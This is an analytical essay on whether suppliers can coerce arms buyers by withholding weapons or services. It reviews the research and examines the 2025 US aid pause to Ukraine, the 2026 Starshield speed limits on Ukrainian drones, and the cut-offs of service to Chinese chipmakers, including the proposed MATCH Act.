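Sislin found that success was more likely when the United States used promises or rewards, sought a change in foreign policy and dealt with a civilian government. It was also more likely when the United States supplied more of the recipient's arms, and in the first half of the Cold War, when American power was generally greater. Israel fits these findings well. But American pressure on Turkey in 1975 failed, even though Turkey also had a civilian government, faced a demand about foreign policy and got nearly all its weapons from the United States.

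The result for promises and rewards suggests that offering arms works better than withholding them. However, Washington may make offers mostly to governments that are already close to agreeing and reserve punishment for those that resist. Offers would then succeed more often even if they were no more persuasive.

Sullivan, Tessman and Li (2011), in *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation*, asked a broader question. They compared American military aid with how cooperatively governments behaved towards the United States from 1990 to 2004. They measured cooperation with events data, which are coded records of what governments do to one another, and controlled for how similar each country's preferences already were to Washington's. They tested seven hypotheses drawn from three theories, which the Scholars Strategy Network's *Is Military Aid an Effective Tool for U.S. Foreign Policy?*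 summarises:

- Under "arms for influence", more aid brings more cooperation, and Washington rewards helpful governments and punishes defiant ones.
- Under "lonely superpower", governments that depend on American aid defy Washington to avoid looking like puppets.
- Under "reverse leverage", aid shows how much Washington needs a country's bases, oil or intelligence, so the recipient can afford to ignore American wishes.

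The evidence mostly supported reverse leverage. With limited exceptions, more military aid was associated with significantly less cooperation. Contrary to the first theory, Washington tended to reduce aid after a government became more cooperative and often increased it after a government became less so. Some countries cooperated more as their aid rose, but formal American allies were less likely to do so.

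Governments may receive more aid because they are uncooperative, which would produce the same pattern even if aid did no harm. Sullivan, Tessman and Li tried to address this with simultaneous equations, which estimate the effect of aid on cooperation and of cooperation on aid together. Such models need a variable that affects one without directly affecting the other, which is hard to find in foreign policy. The study also measured general cooperation instead of responses to particular demands, and a government that regularly votes against the United States at the United Nations can still cancel a drone contract at Washington's request.

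Later research qualifies the 2011 result but does not settle the matter. Spindel (2023), in *Arms for influence?*, used American archives to study Taiwan and Pakistan during the Cold War. She argues that a weaker partner can get more weapons by publicly complaining of mistreatment, because Washington worries about its reputation with other allies. Taiwan succeeded at this and Pakistan failed, which she attributes to their different records of loyalty. Her theory supports the idea of reverse leverage, but does not require the weaker partner to have a base or anything else of material value to withhold. By contrast, Yu Wang's *Bargaining power* finds that the United States gets a slightly larger share of the bargain in its military aid relationships.

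Newer data may help explain the disagreement. *Building Partner Capacity* (Sullivan, Rincon Alvarez and Marx, 2024) sorts American security aid from 2000 to 2019 into types such as weapons, training and law enforcement. It uses the data to study human rights violations and terrorism, and does not repeat the test of cooperation. But a language course and a squadron of fighter jets create very different kinds of dependence, so a study that adds them together could easily miss an effect that only the jets have.

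### The threats that leave no record

All of these results suffer from a selection problem, because threats that work in private rarely leave a record.

Counting only actual cut-offs could greatly understate how often threats to end arms support work. Suppose a supplier quietly threatens 100 buyers and 60 comply. It cuts off the other 40, and eight of those then give way. A researcher who counts only the cut-offs would find a success rate of 20%, but the rate for all the threats would be 68%. The real numbers are unknown, and some of the 60 might have dropped their plans without the threat.

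In 1964, Turkey planned to intervene in Cyprus, as it eventually did ten years later. President Lyndon Johnson sent a harsh letter warning that the United States would not agree to the use of American weapons for an invasion, and Turkey held back. A list of cut-offs would omit this apparent success because it involved only a threat, but would include the failed cut-off of 1975. Johnson's letter also warned that NATO might not protect Turkey if the Soviet Union became involved, so the warning about weapons may not have been decisive.

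The political scientist James Fearon described a related problem in studies of military crises. In *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994), he argued that states consider the visible balance of power and interests before deciding whether to start a crisis. If a defender clearly cares a great deal, only an unusually determined challenger will go ahead. Threats made during the crisis can then fail often, even though the defender's strength has already deterred less determined challengers.

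The same reasoning applies to arms buyers. Turkey knew how much it relied on American parts when it invaded Cyprus, but the intelligence memorandum also found that its leaders had considered a cut-off unthinkable. A dependent buyer that defies its supplier either cares a great deal about the issue or doubts that the supplier will act. In either case, its behaviour is a poor guide to how a typical dependent buyer would respond.

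Sullivan, Tessman and Li addressed one form of selection bias with Heckman models, which first estimate which countries receive aid, then adjust the results for differences between recipients and other countries. The method can correct for Washington's choice of whom to help, but it cannot recover threats that nobody recorded. Sislin's data come closer to filling this gap because they cover promises as well as punishments, but they still include only recorded attempts.

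### Which buyers give way?

The cases suggest the size of the demand matters a good deal. Israel had to disappoint one customer and change how it approved exports. Turkey in 1975 would have had to give up a military position it had just fought for, and Pakistan would have had to stop short of the weapon it most wanted. A small demand also makes it easier to meet Schelling's requirement that the target know how much is enough.

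How vital the buyer considers the issue seems to matter even more. Pakistan saw nuclear weapons as protection against a larger neighbour that had defeated it in 1971. Turkey believed it was protecting Turkish Cypriots and its own southern coast. A threat to withhold weapons will fail if such a country thinks complying is more dangerous than going without them. Indonesia's generals cared deeply about East Timor, but the president who made the decision cared less.

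Other suppliers help a buyer hold out, but they are not essential. Italy and West Germany eased Turkey's shortages in the 1970s, and Pakistan had China. Iran had much less help with its F-14s and still did not trade the hostages for parts. The Stimson Center notes that a new supplier's weapons may not work with the buyer's existing equipment, and that turning to a rival can endanger support for that equipment. That probably explains why Turkey mostly imported from other NATO members when it could not buy from the United States. Sislin found that the odds of success are better when the United States supplies a larger share of the recipient's arms, which also suggests that alternatives matter. However, the six cases suggest that they matter less than the stakes.

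The supplier's own need for the buyer often decides how long a cut-off lasts. The United States wanted to keep its bases in Turkey and needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, and it resumed sales to both without getting what it had asked for. Miller (2026), in *Does the Security Assistance the US Provides Really Work?*, argues that fear of China, Russia and Iran now makes American officials reluctant to attach conditions to aid, because recipients can threaten to turn to a rival. His claim that research clearly shows conditional aid works best is too confident, because the studies disagree considerably and cannot observe many threats. But his account of why American officials hesitate fits what the United States did in Turkey and Pakistan. Its restrictions on Ukraine in 2025 and 2026 raise the same question for a buyer at war.

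The F-35 dispute with Turkey has lasted longer partly because Congress wrote into law the condition that Turkey give up its S-400 missiles. Turkey could not just wait for a friendlier president, as it might have with an executive order. The law also makes it harder for Washington to promise a reward, because Turkey would have to give up the missiles before it could be sure of getting the jets. The administration would have to certify to Congress that the missiles were gone, then wait before transferring any jets. Separate American sanctions over the missile purchase would still have to be dealt with.

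## What happened when Ukraine's American support was restricted in 2025 and 2026?

The United States paused military aid to Ukraine for eight days in March 2025, and Ukraine then accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. The pause was probably the main reason Ukraine agreed so quickly, although the concession was small and depended on Russia's agreement. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones began losing their link to Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite network, when they flew faster than about 161 km/h. The limit stopped or slowed many drone missions. But nobody has publicly made a demand in connection with it or admitted ordering it, so there is no good evidence that it changed Ukrainian policy.

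### The pause of March 2025

On 28 February 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky went to the White House to sign an agreement giving the United States a share of future revenue from Ukraine's minerals. He argued with President Trump and Vice President Vance in front of the cameras and left without signing. On 3 March Trump paused military aid, including weapons already on their way. Officials said the pause would last until Ukraine's leaders showed a good-faith commitment to peace. Two days later CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that the United States had also stopped sharing intelligence.

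Losing American intelligence affected Ukraine sooner than losing American weapons. Ukraine had stocks of shells and missiles, and European countries were still sending their own, so eight days without American deliveries made little difference at the front. Intelligence stopped at once. American data had helped Ukraine choose targets for its longer-range missiles and warned it of Russian air attacks. The satellite company Maxar also cut Ukrainian users off from images they received through an American government programme. European allies could replace only some of the lost intelligence and imagery.

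Ukraine's worst setback that week came in Kursk, a Russian region where its forces had held territory since August 2024. Russia announced on 13 March that it had retaken Sudzha, the main town there. Ukraine had been losing ground in Kursk for months, and Russian drones were already attacking its main supply road before the pause in American intelligence. Some Ukrainian soldiers blamed the setback on the missing intelligence, which probably made the retreat harder.

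The pause also reportedly affected Ukraine's F-16 fighters, which came from European countries but carry American jamming pods. The pods confuse enemy radars, and engineers have to reprogram them as those radars change, much as they update the F-35's mission data. The American 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing had prepared the pods for Ukraine in 2024, but Forbes reported in the week of the pause that this support had stopped. The jets could still fly and jam with their last settings, so a few days without updates probably mattered little, but after several months without them, Russian missiles would have been more likely to hit the jets.

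### What Kyiv agreed to

On 4 March Zelensky called the White House meeting regrettable and said he was ready to sign the minerals agreement at any time. He also proposed a truce in the air and at sea if Russia would do the same. A week later, American and Ukrainian delegations met in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. Ukraine accepted an immediate 30-day ceasefire on condition that Russia accepted it too, and the two sides announced in a joint statement that the United States would lift its pause on intelligence sharing and resume military aid straight away.

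Russia did not accept the full ceasefire. On 18 March, President Putin agreed only to stop attacks on energy facilities for 30 days, and each side soon accused the other of breaking that promise. Ukraine and the United States signed the minerals agreement on 30 April.

The pause is better evidence of leverage than most of the older cut-offs. Washington's demand was vague at first, but by the Jeddah talks it had become a specific proposal. Zelensky had insisted that any ceasefire include security guarantees for Ukraine, but on 11 March he accepted one without them. The same statement recorded his acceptance and ended the pause, and governments rarely publish anything closer to an explicit exchange.

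Other causes contributed, though. On 2 March, the day before the pause began, France had publicly suggested a one-month truce covering the air, the sea and energy facilities, and Zelensky's first offer closely resembled it. He had gone to Washington to sign the minerals agreement, so his renewed willingness to sign was hardly a concession. After the quarrel he would have needed to repair relations with Trump even if the weapons had kept coming. Ukraine also gave up little by accepting a ceasefire that Russia was likely to refuse, and doing so put the blame on Moscow.

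The pause in American support is the best explanation for why Zelensky moved within days from proposing a partial truce to accepting a full ceasefire. It is weak evidence that Washington could have obtained larger concessions the same way. Ukraine did not agree at Jeddah to give up land or limit its army, and a threat that secures a conditional ceasefire may not secure either of those.

In July 2025 the Pentagon again held back some air-defence missiles and other munitions, citing concern about American stocks, and Trump resumed deliveries about a week later. The United States made no known demand that time, so Ukraine had fewer missiles to defend itself with and nothing it could concede to get them back.

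### Why a speed limit disables a drone

Starlink, SpaceX's commercial satellite service, had also come up during the March quarrel. On 9 March 2025, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that Ukraine's front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, then promised never to do so. The trouble in October 2026 concerned Starshield, a service for governments that uses the same technology with stronger encryption.

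Ukrainian forces mostly use Starlink for communications and data, according to *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026). Drone pilots use Starshield to steer interceptors into Russian attack drones and to strike depots and command posts up to 125 miles behind the front.

The failures began the night before 14 October, without notice to the armed forces. *'We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor'* (Stanciuc, 2026) collects the early reports, which differ on the speed at which Starlink terminals lost connection. Politico found that moving terminals dropped out at speeds from 72 to 161 km/h, depending on the vehicle and the unit. One army corps told the Financial Times that its pilot lost the link for 10 to 20 seconds at a time at 110 to 120 km/h. Zelensky and most later accounts give 161 km/h, or 100 mph.

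The drone can still fly faster than the limit, but it then loses its satellite link and the live video the pilot uses to steer.

For an interceptor, that usually means missing the target. The Russian jet-powered drones fly at about 400 km/h, so one that has passed an interceptor held to 161 km/h gains about four kilometres on it every minute. A slower drone can still hit a faster one that flies straight, but only if it starts from in front. The condition is:

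sin θ ≤ v / u

Here v is the interceptor's speed, u is the target's speed, and θ is the angle between the target's course and a line from the target to the interceptor. An interceptor flying at 161 km/h against a target flying at 400 km/h must start within about 24 degrees of the target's course. If it launches when the target is 10 km away along that course, it can cover about 4 km on each side of the course. Cook reports that the cap halved the speed of some of Ukraine's most-used drones, which implies they had flown at about 320 km/h. At that speed the angle would be 53 degrees and the distance covered about 13 km on each side. The cap therefore left large gaps between interceptor crews, even without counting the time they need to notice a target and launch.

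Slow flight gives Russian air defences longer to shoot at strike drones. At 161 km/h, a 200 km flight takes about 75 minutes. Stanciuc reports that slower drones were also harder to launch. A commander of one medium-range strike unit told Politico that all its operations were on hold and compared the effect to "a nuclear strike against us". His unit had used a single satellite-connected drone to relay signals to others, so losing one link could stop the whole group.

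The commander's remark came in the first days, and other units seem to have suffered less. In November Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, said Russia was intercepting more of the strike drones, but it was still hard to tell how the limits were affecting the wider battle. Zelensky said some Russian attacks had got through because interceptors could not reach them in time. Neither he nor the army has published figures that would distinguish these failures from those caused by Ukraine's shortage of other air defences.

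### A setting that depended on place

Ukraine took vehicles with Starshield terminals to other European countries to repeat the speed tests. By 17 October Zelensky had reported that the terminals worked normally there, and he called the restriction "a planned operation".

The tests are good evidence against faulty terminals, which would presumably have failed in both places. They also suggest a setting that applied only to certain areas, which is technically simple for a network that has to know where each terminal is to serve it. But the tests cannot show that someone chose the setting deliberately, because an error in SpaceX's map of service areas would have had the same result. Zelensky did not say how fast the vehicles went, but few vehicles can hold more than 161 km/h on a road, so the tests are probably more informative about the dropouts at lower speeds.

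SpaceX had already restricted fast-moving Starlink terminals over Ukraine in early 2026, after Kyiv asked for help in stopping Russian attack drones from using them. The company therefore had a way to cut off drones while leaving soldiers in trenches connected, and could have applied it to Ukraine's drones on purpose or by accident.

### From October to December

The first cap lasted ten days. On 24 October Zelensky announced that the terminals were back to their previous speeds. Zoria (2026), in *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links*, reported the cap's return on 12 November, after several days of disruption along the whole front and over Russian-occupied territory.

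SpaceX denied this. *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin* (Altman, 2026) quotes an official as saying, "There has been no change." Zelensky said the next day that the company had told Ukraine there were no restrictions and blamed any problems on "some kind of technical issue", an explanation he rejected. Both replies could be true if a fault arose without anyone changing the settings. However, Ukrainian units kept finding the same round figure of 100 mph, which looks more like a programmed limit than a fault.

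Zelensky told the BBC that the limits had changed by late November and now applied in occupied areas. *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026) cites two military sources who said the same. One said there had "clearly been a political decision". The other said the limits had caused very heavy losses on some missions and forced the army to cancel others. The limits particularly affected the FP-2, a Ukrainian strike drone that can carry 200 kg and fly up to 700 km.

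A random fault would be unlikely to follow the front line so closely, but a mistaken map might, because SpaceX has to treat occupied territory differently to keep Russian troops off its network. A deliberate limit seems more likely than a mistaken map by this stage, since Ukraine had been complaining for weeks and SpaceX had had ample time to correct an error.

The narrower limit still hurt air defence. Zelensky said that interceptors often reached jet-powered drones only after the drones had crossed into Ukrainian-held territory, and ABC News' *Zelenskyy warns Starshield restrictions threaten Ukraine’s energy defenses* (2026) reported his concern for the power system as winter began. In 24 Канал's *Ограничение Starshield над всей Украиной, включая ТОТ* (2026), he also objects on political grounds, calling a speed limit over occupied land a "very, very bad signal" because the land is Ukraine's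 sovereign territory.

The two governments still disagreed about Starlink in December. On 2 December the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said in Brussels that he had checked Starlink the night before and that it was working as it should. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said the same day that speed limits remained, according to the Ukrainian site h.ua's *США й Україна розійшлися в оцінці роботи Starlink* (2026). On 6 December the Russian state outlet Vesti reported that Zelensky had again referred to existing limits on Starshield, in remarks to the American channel Newsmax (Миронов, *Зеленский заявил об ограничениях доступа Украины к системе Starshield*, 2026).

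### Who gave the order?

Musk and the Trump administration each deny responsibility, and the newspapers' anonymous sources disagree. On 15 October Reuters cited two American officials for the claim that the order came from the White House (Banco and Slattery (2026), in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*). Rubio called such reports "categorically false" in remarks carried by UNN's *Ukraine does not have access to Starshield* (2026). The main accounts are:

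| Source | When | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | 14 October | The US government owns and controls Starshield; the military and ultimately the president decide any limits |
| Reuters, citing two US officials | 15 October | The order came from inside the White House |
| The Telegraph, citing a senior source | 16 October | Musk and Trump "were both in it" |
| Rubio | By 18 October | Nobody in the White House ordered a slowdown |
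| The Wall Street Journal | October | Musk gave the order; its sources disagreed about the circumstances |
| SpaceX | November | Nothing has changed; any problem is technical |

Some of these accounts can be true together. SpaceX runs the network, so its staff would have had to enter any limit, whoever wanted it. Musk could have given the instruction, as the Journal reported, after someone in the White House asked for it, as Reuters reported. The Telegraph's source also suggests this. But Musk could also have acted alone, and the officials who spoke to Reuters may have known only part of what happened. In late November, Zelensky linked the technical side to SpaceX but said he did not know who had made the political decision.

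The official denials are also hard to reconcile. Musk also accused Ukraine of violating the civilian Starlink system's terms of service by using it for lethal attacks, and said SpaceX had closed this "loophole". That sounds like SpaceX deliberately restricted service for a commercial reason. Yet he had said limits on Starshield were a matter for the government. Rubio said Ukraine had no access to Starshield at all, which would mean its drones were using something else.

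On 5 November, however, a senior Ukrainian diplomat said Ukraine has a contract with the US government for Starshield that expires in 2027 (The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says* (2026)). Rubio may have meant a separate arrangement, which he said Ukraine had requested, for strikes deep inside Russia. On 2 December he said Starshield contracts were unfinished, which could refer to the same request or to the renewal. Ukraine's military describes Starshield as a service running on Starlink terminals, so officials may be using the two names for different things. None of this explains why terminals that had worked on 13 October failed the next morning.

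When the Starshield speed cap returned in Ukraine, American senators were demanding to know who had ordered the limits, according to *Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine* (Bellini, 2026). Trump said on 16 November that he had not heard of any restrictions on Starlink, though the dispute had been in the news for a month by then.

### What was the limit for?

Three explanations for the limit have some support. Musk says SpaceX was enforcing its terms of service. Another explanation is that someone in Washington wanted to prevent certain Ukrainian strikes. Zelensky had repeatedly asked Trump to let Ukraine use Starshield against missile launchers inside Russia, arguing that destroying launchers would save more lives than waiting for interceptors (Zoria (2026), in *Kill the archer, not the arrows*). The Luxembourg newspaper Tageblatt suggested that a request from Kyiv might have led to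 the trouble (*US‑Außenminister Rubio weist Vorwurf gezielter Starlink-Drosselung der Ukrainer zurück* (2026)), and it may have meant this one. But a limit over Ukraine is an odd way to refuse permission for strikes inside Russia.

The third explanation is pressure over the peace talks. The November limits appeared while American negotiators were meeting Putin, and Altman cites a Financial Times report that some Ukrainians believed the aim was to make Kyiv give up territory. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military communications who advises Zelensky, had already linked the October cap to politics. The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) quotes him saying it "cannot be a coincidence". The timing is suggestive, but the talks and fighting had gone on for so long that almost any disruption would have coincided with some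 diplomatic event.

No American official is known to have told Ukraine what it must do to get full speed back. Ukraine made no known concession before the easing of 24 October, and Kyiv was still complaining loudly when the limits over Ukrainian-held land were later eased. The episode therefore fails the first step of the test for leverage. A private demand is possible, but Ukraine does not seem to have met one in full by early December, since the limits over occupied territory remained and Ukraine had not agreed to hand over land.

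Any threat would also have been poor by Schelling's standards, because Ukraine's government could not be sure who was responsible or what would satisfy them. Secrecy protects whoever gave the order from Congress and allies, but makes it harder to bargain with the victim.

No bargain was necessary if the aim was only to stop certain missions. A supplier that can limit a service by speed and place can prevent fast drone flights over Donetsk without interrupting soldiers' messages. Such a limit is narrower than the March 2025 pause, and it may be politically easier to sustain because most of the support continues. Sybiha said in December that the United States was passing on intelligence and delivering the weapons Ukraine had paid for without delay.

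Limiting a service also works much faster than ending support for a delivered jet such as the F-35. Starshield stops working as soon as SpaceX stops providing it, because the company keeps control of the satellites and the software that connects them. Ukraine cannot stockpile satellite connectivity. The supplier can restore service just as quickly, so it can easily cut access for a few days and deny it afterwards.

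### Looking for another network

Ukraine is trying to reduce this dependence but has no replacement close to ready. It has put a first satellite of its own into orbit and plans a network of about 100. Altman reports that Ukrainian officials admit this network will not come close to replacing SpaceX's. A satellite in low orbit passes over a given place in minutes, so continuous coverage takes many, and SpaceX has thousands. A network of 100 could carry some of the most important military messages, but probably not live video for many drones.

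The nearest European alternative to Starlink is OneWeb, a network of about 600 satellites owned by the French company Eutelsat. By April 2025, Germany was paying for its use in Ukraine. Eutelsat said then that it had fewer than 1,000 terminals there, while Ukraine had about 50,000 from Starlink. OneWeb's terminals are also larger and more expensive, which is a serious drawback for single-use drones, though it matters little at a headquarters. The European Union is building another network, IRIS², but does not expect it to be in full service until around 2030.

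Drone makers can also control drones by radio from the ground. Hills and the curve of the earth limit its range, but aircraft can relay the signal further. Software on board can guide the drone for the last part of its flight, when losing the pilot's video does the most harm. These methods would let Ukraine carry out some missions without satellites, though with less range or accuracy. At least one major Ukrainian arms maker was reconsidering its reliance on Starlink after the October cap.

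European governments reacted to both episodes, but they could offer more money than technology. On 4 March 2025, the day after the first pause began, the European Commission proposed a plan to raise up to €800 billion for defence. The plan was already in preparation, so the pause at most added urgency. A few days later the Polish foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, whose country pays for many of Ukraine's Starlink terminals, said that Poland would have to look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable. Musk called him a "small man" and said there was no substitute for Starlink. Poland continued to pay for the service.

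In the autumn of 2026, European defence ministers asked for a clear explanation of the disruptions, h.ua reports. The European Union was also considering rules that could restrict SpaceX in its market. Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, warned that such restrictions could cause "devastating" losses for European businesses, and SpaceX warned that the plans could degrade Starlink connections in Ukraine (NV's *U.S. warns of “devastating” fallout if Europe blocks Starlink* (2026)). Europe's large market gives it some power over the company, but until Ukraine has another network, European governments can hardly use that power without putting Ukraine's service at risk.

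## What has withdrawing service from Chinese chip factories achieved?

Withdrawing foreign engineers and parts stopped one Chinese chip factory for years and set another back by months, but it has not changed China's chip policy. In both cases, most of the engineers who left worked for American companies. ASML still services many of its deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines in China, so nobody has seen how Chinese factories would cope without that service. The MATCH Act, which Congress may pass in December 2026, could put this to the test. The bill has also put the Netherlands under pressure from its ally, the United States.

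### Fujian Jinhua

The state-backed company Fujian Jinhua had a new factory, costing more than $5 billion, for making DRAM, the working memory in computers. Its manufacturing process came from UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, and the American company Micron accused both companies of stealing its designs. On 29 October 2018 the US Commerce Department announced that it was putting Jinhua on the Entity List, which meant exporters would need a licence to supply it with American goods or technology. Three days later, American prosecutors announced criminal charges against Jinhua and UMC.

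Engineers from the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA left Jinhua's factory within days, while it was still preparing for volume production. UMC also suspended its work on the project. In January 2019 the Financial Times reported that Jinhua would stop production that March because it lacked materials and equipment.

The factory did not become a significant producer for years. By late 2024 the trade press was reporting that Jinhua was selling DDR4, an older type of memory, at very low prices. The delay was therefore about five years, and Jinhua's product was a generation behind when it reached the market.

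UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, but an American judge acquitted Jinhua in February 2024. By then the factory had already lost more than five years. The case shows how much damage a withdrawal can do. It does not test whether a withdrawal gives Washington leverage, because Washington had not published any steps that Jinhua could take to get the engineers back.

### YMTC and the rules of October 2022

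Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) was much better established. It makes NAND flash, the memory that stores files in phones and laptops, by stacking layers of memory cells. By 2022 it was close to the best foreign companies, and Apple was considering its chips for iPhones.

The Commerce Department's rules of 7 October 2022 covered people as well as goods. American citizens, residents and companies needed a licence to support Chinese factories making advanced chips, which for NAND memory meant chips with 128 layers or more. The Wall Street Journal reported within a week that American toolmakers had stopped supporting equipment already installed at YMTC, paused new installations and pulled out staff. ASML told its American employees to stop serving all customers in China while it worked out what the rules meant. KLA stopped some supplies even to a Chinese factory owned by the South Korean company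 SK Hynix, until Washington exempted the factory.

In December 2022 the Commerce Department added YMTC to the Entity List. The research firm TrendForce predicted that the company might have to leave the market for this kind of memory by 2024. YMTC reportedly cut about a tenth of its staff and delayed its second factory.

The prediction was wrong. State investors put about $7 billion into YMTC in early 2023, and the company turned to Chinese toolmakers for much of the equipment it could no longer get from the United States. YMTC was expanding again by early 2025, when the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a retail drive and found a new YMTC chip with about 270 working layers, close to what the South Korean leaders were selling.

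Timing probably explains much of the difference between the two companies. Jinhua lost its engineers and its source of technology in the same week, before it had a working production line. YMTC had its own process, experienced staff and machines that already worked. Its product also depends more on etching deep holes than on printing the finest patterns, and etching is among Chinese toolmakers' strongest areas. A company that makes advanced processors would find it harder to do without foreign lithography.

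SMIC, China's largest maker of processors, has not had to manage without Dutch help. It lost American support for its advanced production lines after October 2022, yet in August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a seven-nanometre SMIC processor. In December 2025, TechInsights reported that another Huawei phone contained a chip made with an improved SMIC process. SMIC made both chips on DUV machines from the Dutch company ASML. Its progress therefore shows that China can get by with less American help, but is weak evidence of how China would manage without Dutch help.

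### Which machines can ASML service now?

ASML cannot sell its EUV machines to China, but it can still sell some immersion DUV machines, which print through a thin layer of water to make finer patterns. The Dutch government has required a licence to export the newer models since September 2023, and it extended the requirement to two older ones, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, in September 2024. Washington had already restricted sales of these two to advanced Chinese factories in 2023, citing their American parts. In written answers published on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site, the trade minister described the policy as country-neutral and said it aimed to disturb the market as little as possible.

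Servicing the restricted machines also requires Dutch permission when it involves controlled parts, software or technical knowledge. Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that the Dutch government planned to let some of ASML's service licences lapse at the end of the year. The government does not publish individual licences, so it is hard to tell how many lapsed. Service did not end, since ASML was planning a repair centre in Beijing in early 2025.

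American rules still limit what American companies and citizens can do at advanced Chinese factories, but since October 2023 Washington has exempted most citizens who work for companies based in allied countries. When it extended its controls to more foreign-made tools in December 2024, it also exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan. The MATCH Act would close the remaining gap between American and allied rules. The bill would ban exports of all immersion DUV machines to China and restrict servicing further, according to *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (van Gerven, 2026).

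Press reports often say that China has about 1,400 ASML machines. The number seems to come from Shen Bo, who ran ASML's Chinese business, in remarks quoted by Chinese media in 2023. He reportedly counted measuring machines as well as lithography machines, and older kinds as well as immersion DUV. No known ASML filing or government document confirms the total. The number that matter for advanced chips is certainly much smaller. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a Washington think tank that supports the bill, puts China's imports of older DUV machines in the hundreds.

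### What the MATCH Act would do

Members of both parties introduced the bill in April 2026. Its original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), covers every immersion DUV machine, regardless of its precision, and certain tools for etching and for depositing metals. It also covers any other chipmaking equipment that China cannot produce in large numbers at comparable quality. The controls apply to all of China, except for existing factories that foreign companies own and run.

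The bill would apply stricter rules to particular companies. According to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), one of the Senate sponsors, it would cut off all foreign exports, servicing and technical support to every factory run by SMIC, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the DRAM maker CXMT. The House text adds Chinese toolmakers and covers any factory that one of these companies has ever owned. It also covers their joint-venture partners, which would make it harder to move the machines to a company with a different name.

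The bill defines servicing broadly. The definition includes repair, calibration, software updates, training, troubleshooting and sharing good maintenance practices, whether remotely or in person. An ASML engineer who explained a fault to a SMIC technician over the phone would therefore be servicing the machine.

Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they did not, the American government would have to impose its own on their companies, either by claiming jurisdiction over the machines or by restricting the parts inside them. The claim could cover any item with any amount of controlled American content, or with a chip that was presumably designed or made using American technology. Almost all modern machines would meet that definition. Washington also has more practical leverage over ASML, whose DUV machines use light sources from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego.

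Representative Michael Baumgartner, the main House sponsor, offered the House Foreign Affairs Committee a milder text later that month, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). Negotiators have since changed the terms again. Congress had not published the final text by 4 December, so the last column below relies on a news article, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which partly repeats Bloomberg's reporting.

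| | Original bill, 2 April | Substitute, 20 April | Defence bill, as reported on 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days | Not reported |
| Exports to listed factories | Licence required, always refused | Licence required, normally refused | Restricted |
| Servicing at listed factories | Licence required, always refused | Licence required, normally refused | American permission required |

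Faisal describes the latest servicing rule as a softening, because companies such as ASML could ask for permission. But if officials started from a presumption of refusal, as in the April substitute, the rule could still be close to a ban. If they approved routine repairs, Chinese factories might face little more than delays.

The MATCH Act is likely to pass as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) notes that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed another. House and Senate leaders agreed to add the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that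 on 3 December Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the measures for the first time. His was the last approval the leaders needed, but both chambers still had to vote on the bill and the president had to sign it.

### Would losing ASML's service stop the machines?

FDD Action, which supports the bill, argues that the machines need constant attention from the engineers who build them, and that ending this service could make Huawei's fleet obsolete within a few years. The general argument is sound, since ASML's EUV machines also depend heavily on parts and staff from ASML. But DUV machines are older and simpler, and Chinese technicians have worked beside ASML's engineers for many years. Nobody has published figures on how long a DUV machine runs without ASML's help, so FDD Action's estimate of a few years is a guess.

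Chinese factories have already found ways to do some of the servicing. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that they were upgrading older ASML machines with second-hand stages, lenses and sensors, and hiring outside engineers to fit them. This suggests that many machines would keep running for some time under a servicing ban. They would probably run less accurately, which matters most for advanced chips. SMIC would suffer most, because it prints several patterns on the same wafer, and small errors in lining them up ruin more chips at each step.

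The notice period also gives factories time to build up stocks. If a factory buys parts at k times the rate it uses them, for n months before a ban, it ends up with this many months of extra supply:

(k − 1) × n

A factory that doubled its purchases during the 150 days would gain about five months' worth of extra parts. If it had started when the bill appeared in April 2026, and the bill became law at the end of December, it would have about 14 months' worth. ASML might refuse to sell so many parts, and the factory would still need people who know how to fit them. The bill's sponsors saw the danger of stockpiling, since the text allows an extension only if officials report on what they have done to prevent it.

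China's purchases of whole machines probably show the same behaviour on a larger scale. ASML's sales to China rose from about €2.9 billion in 2022 to about €10.2 billion in 2024, or from 14% to 36% of its total sales. Some of this was old orders that ASML could fill because other customers had postponed theirs. Chinese companies also had good reason to buy before the rules tightened further. ASML expects China's share to be about 20% in 2026, but China still has the machines delivered earlier. Each of them weakens the effect of a ban on sales and makes a ban on service more important.

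### Chinese replacements

ASML's main objection to the bill is that it would speed up China's development of competing technology. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, made this argument to reporters in October 2026, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), a Global Times article that relays Reuters. ASML has a large commercial interest in opposing the bill, with up to $9 billion in sales at risk according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026).

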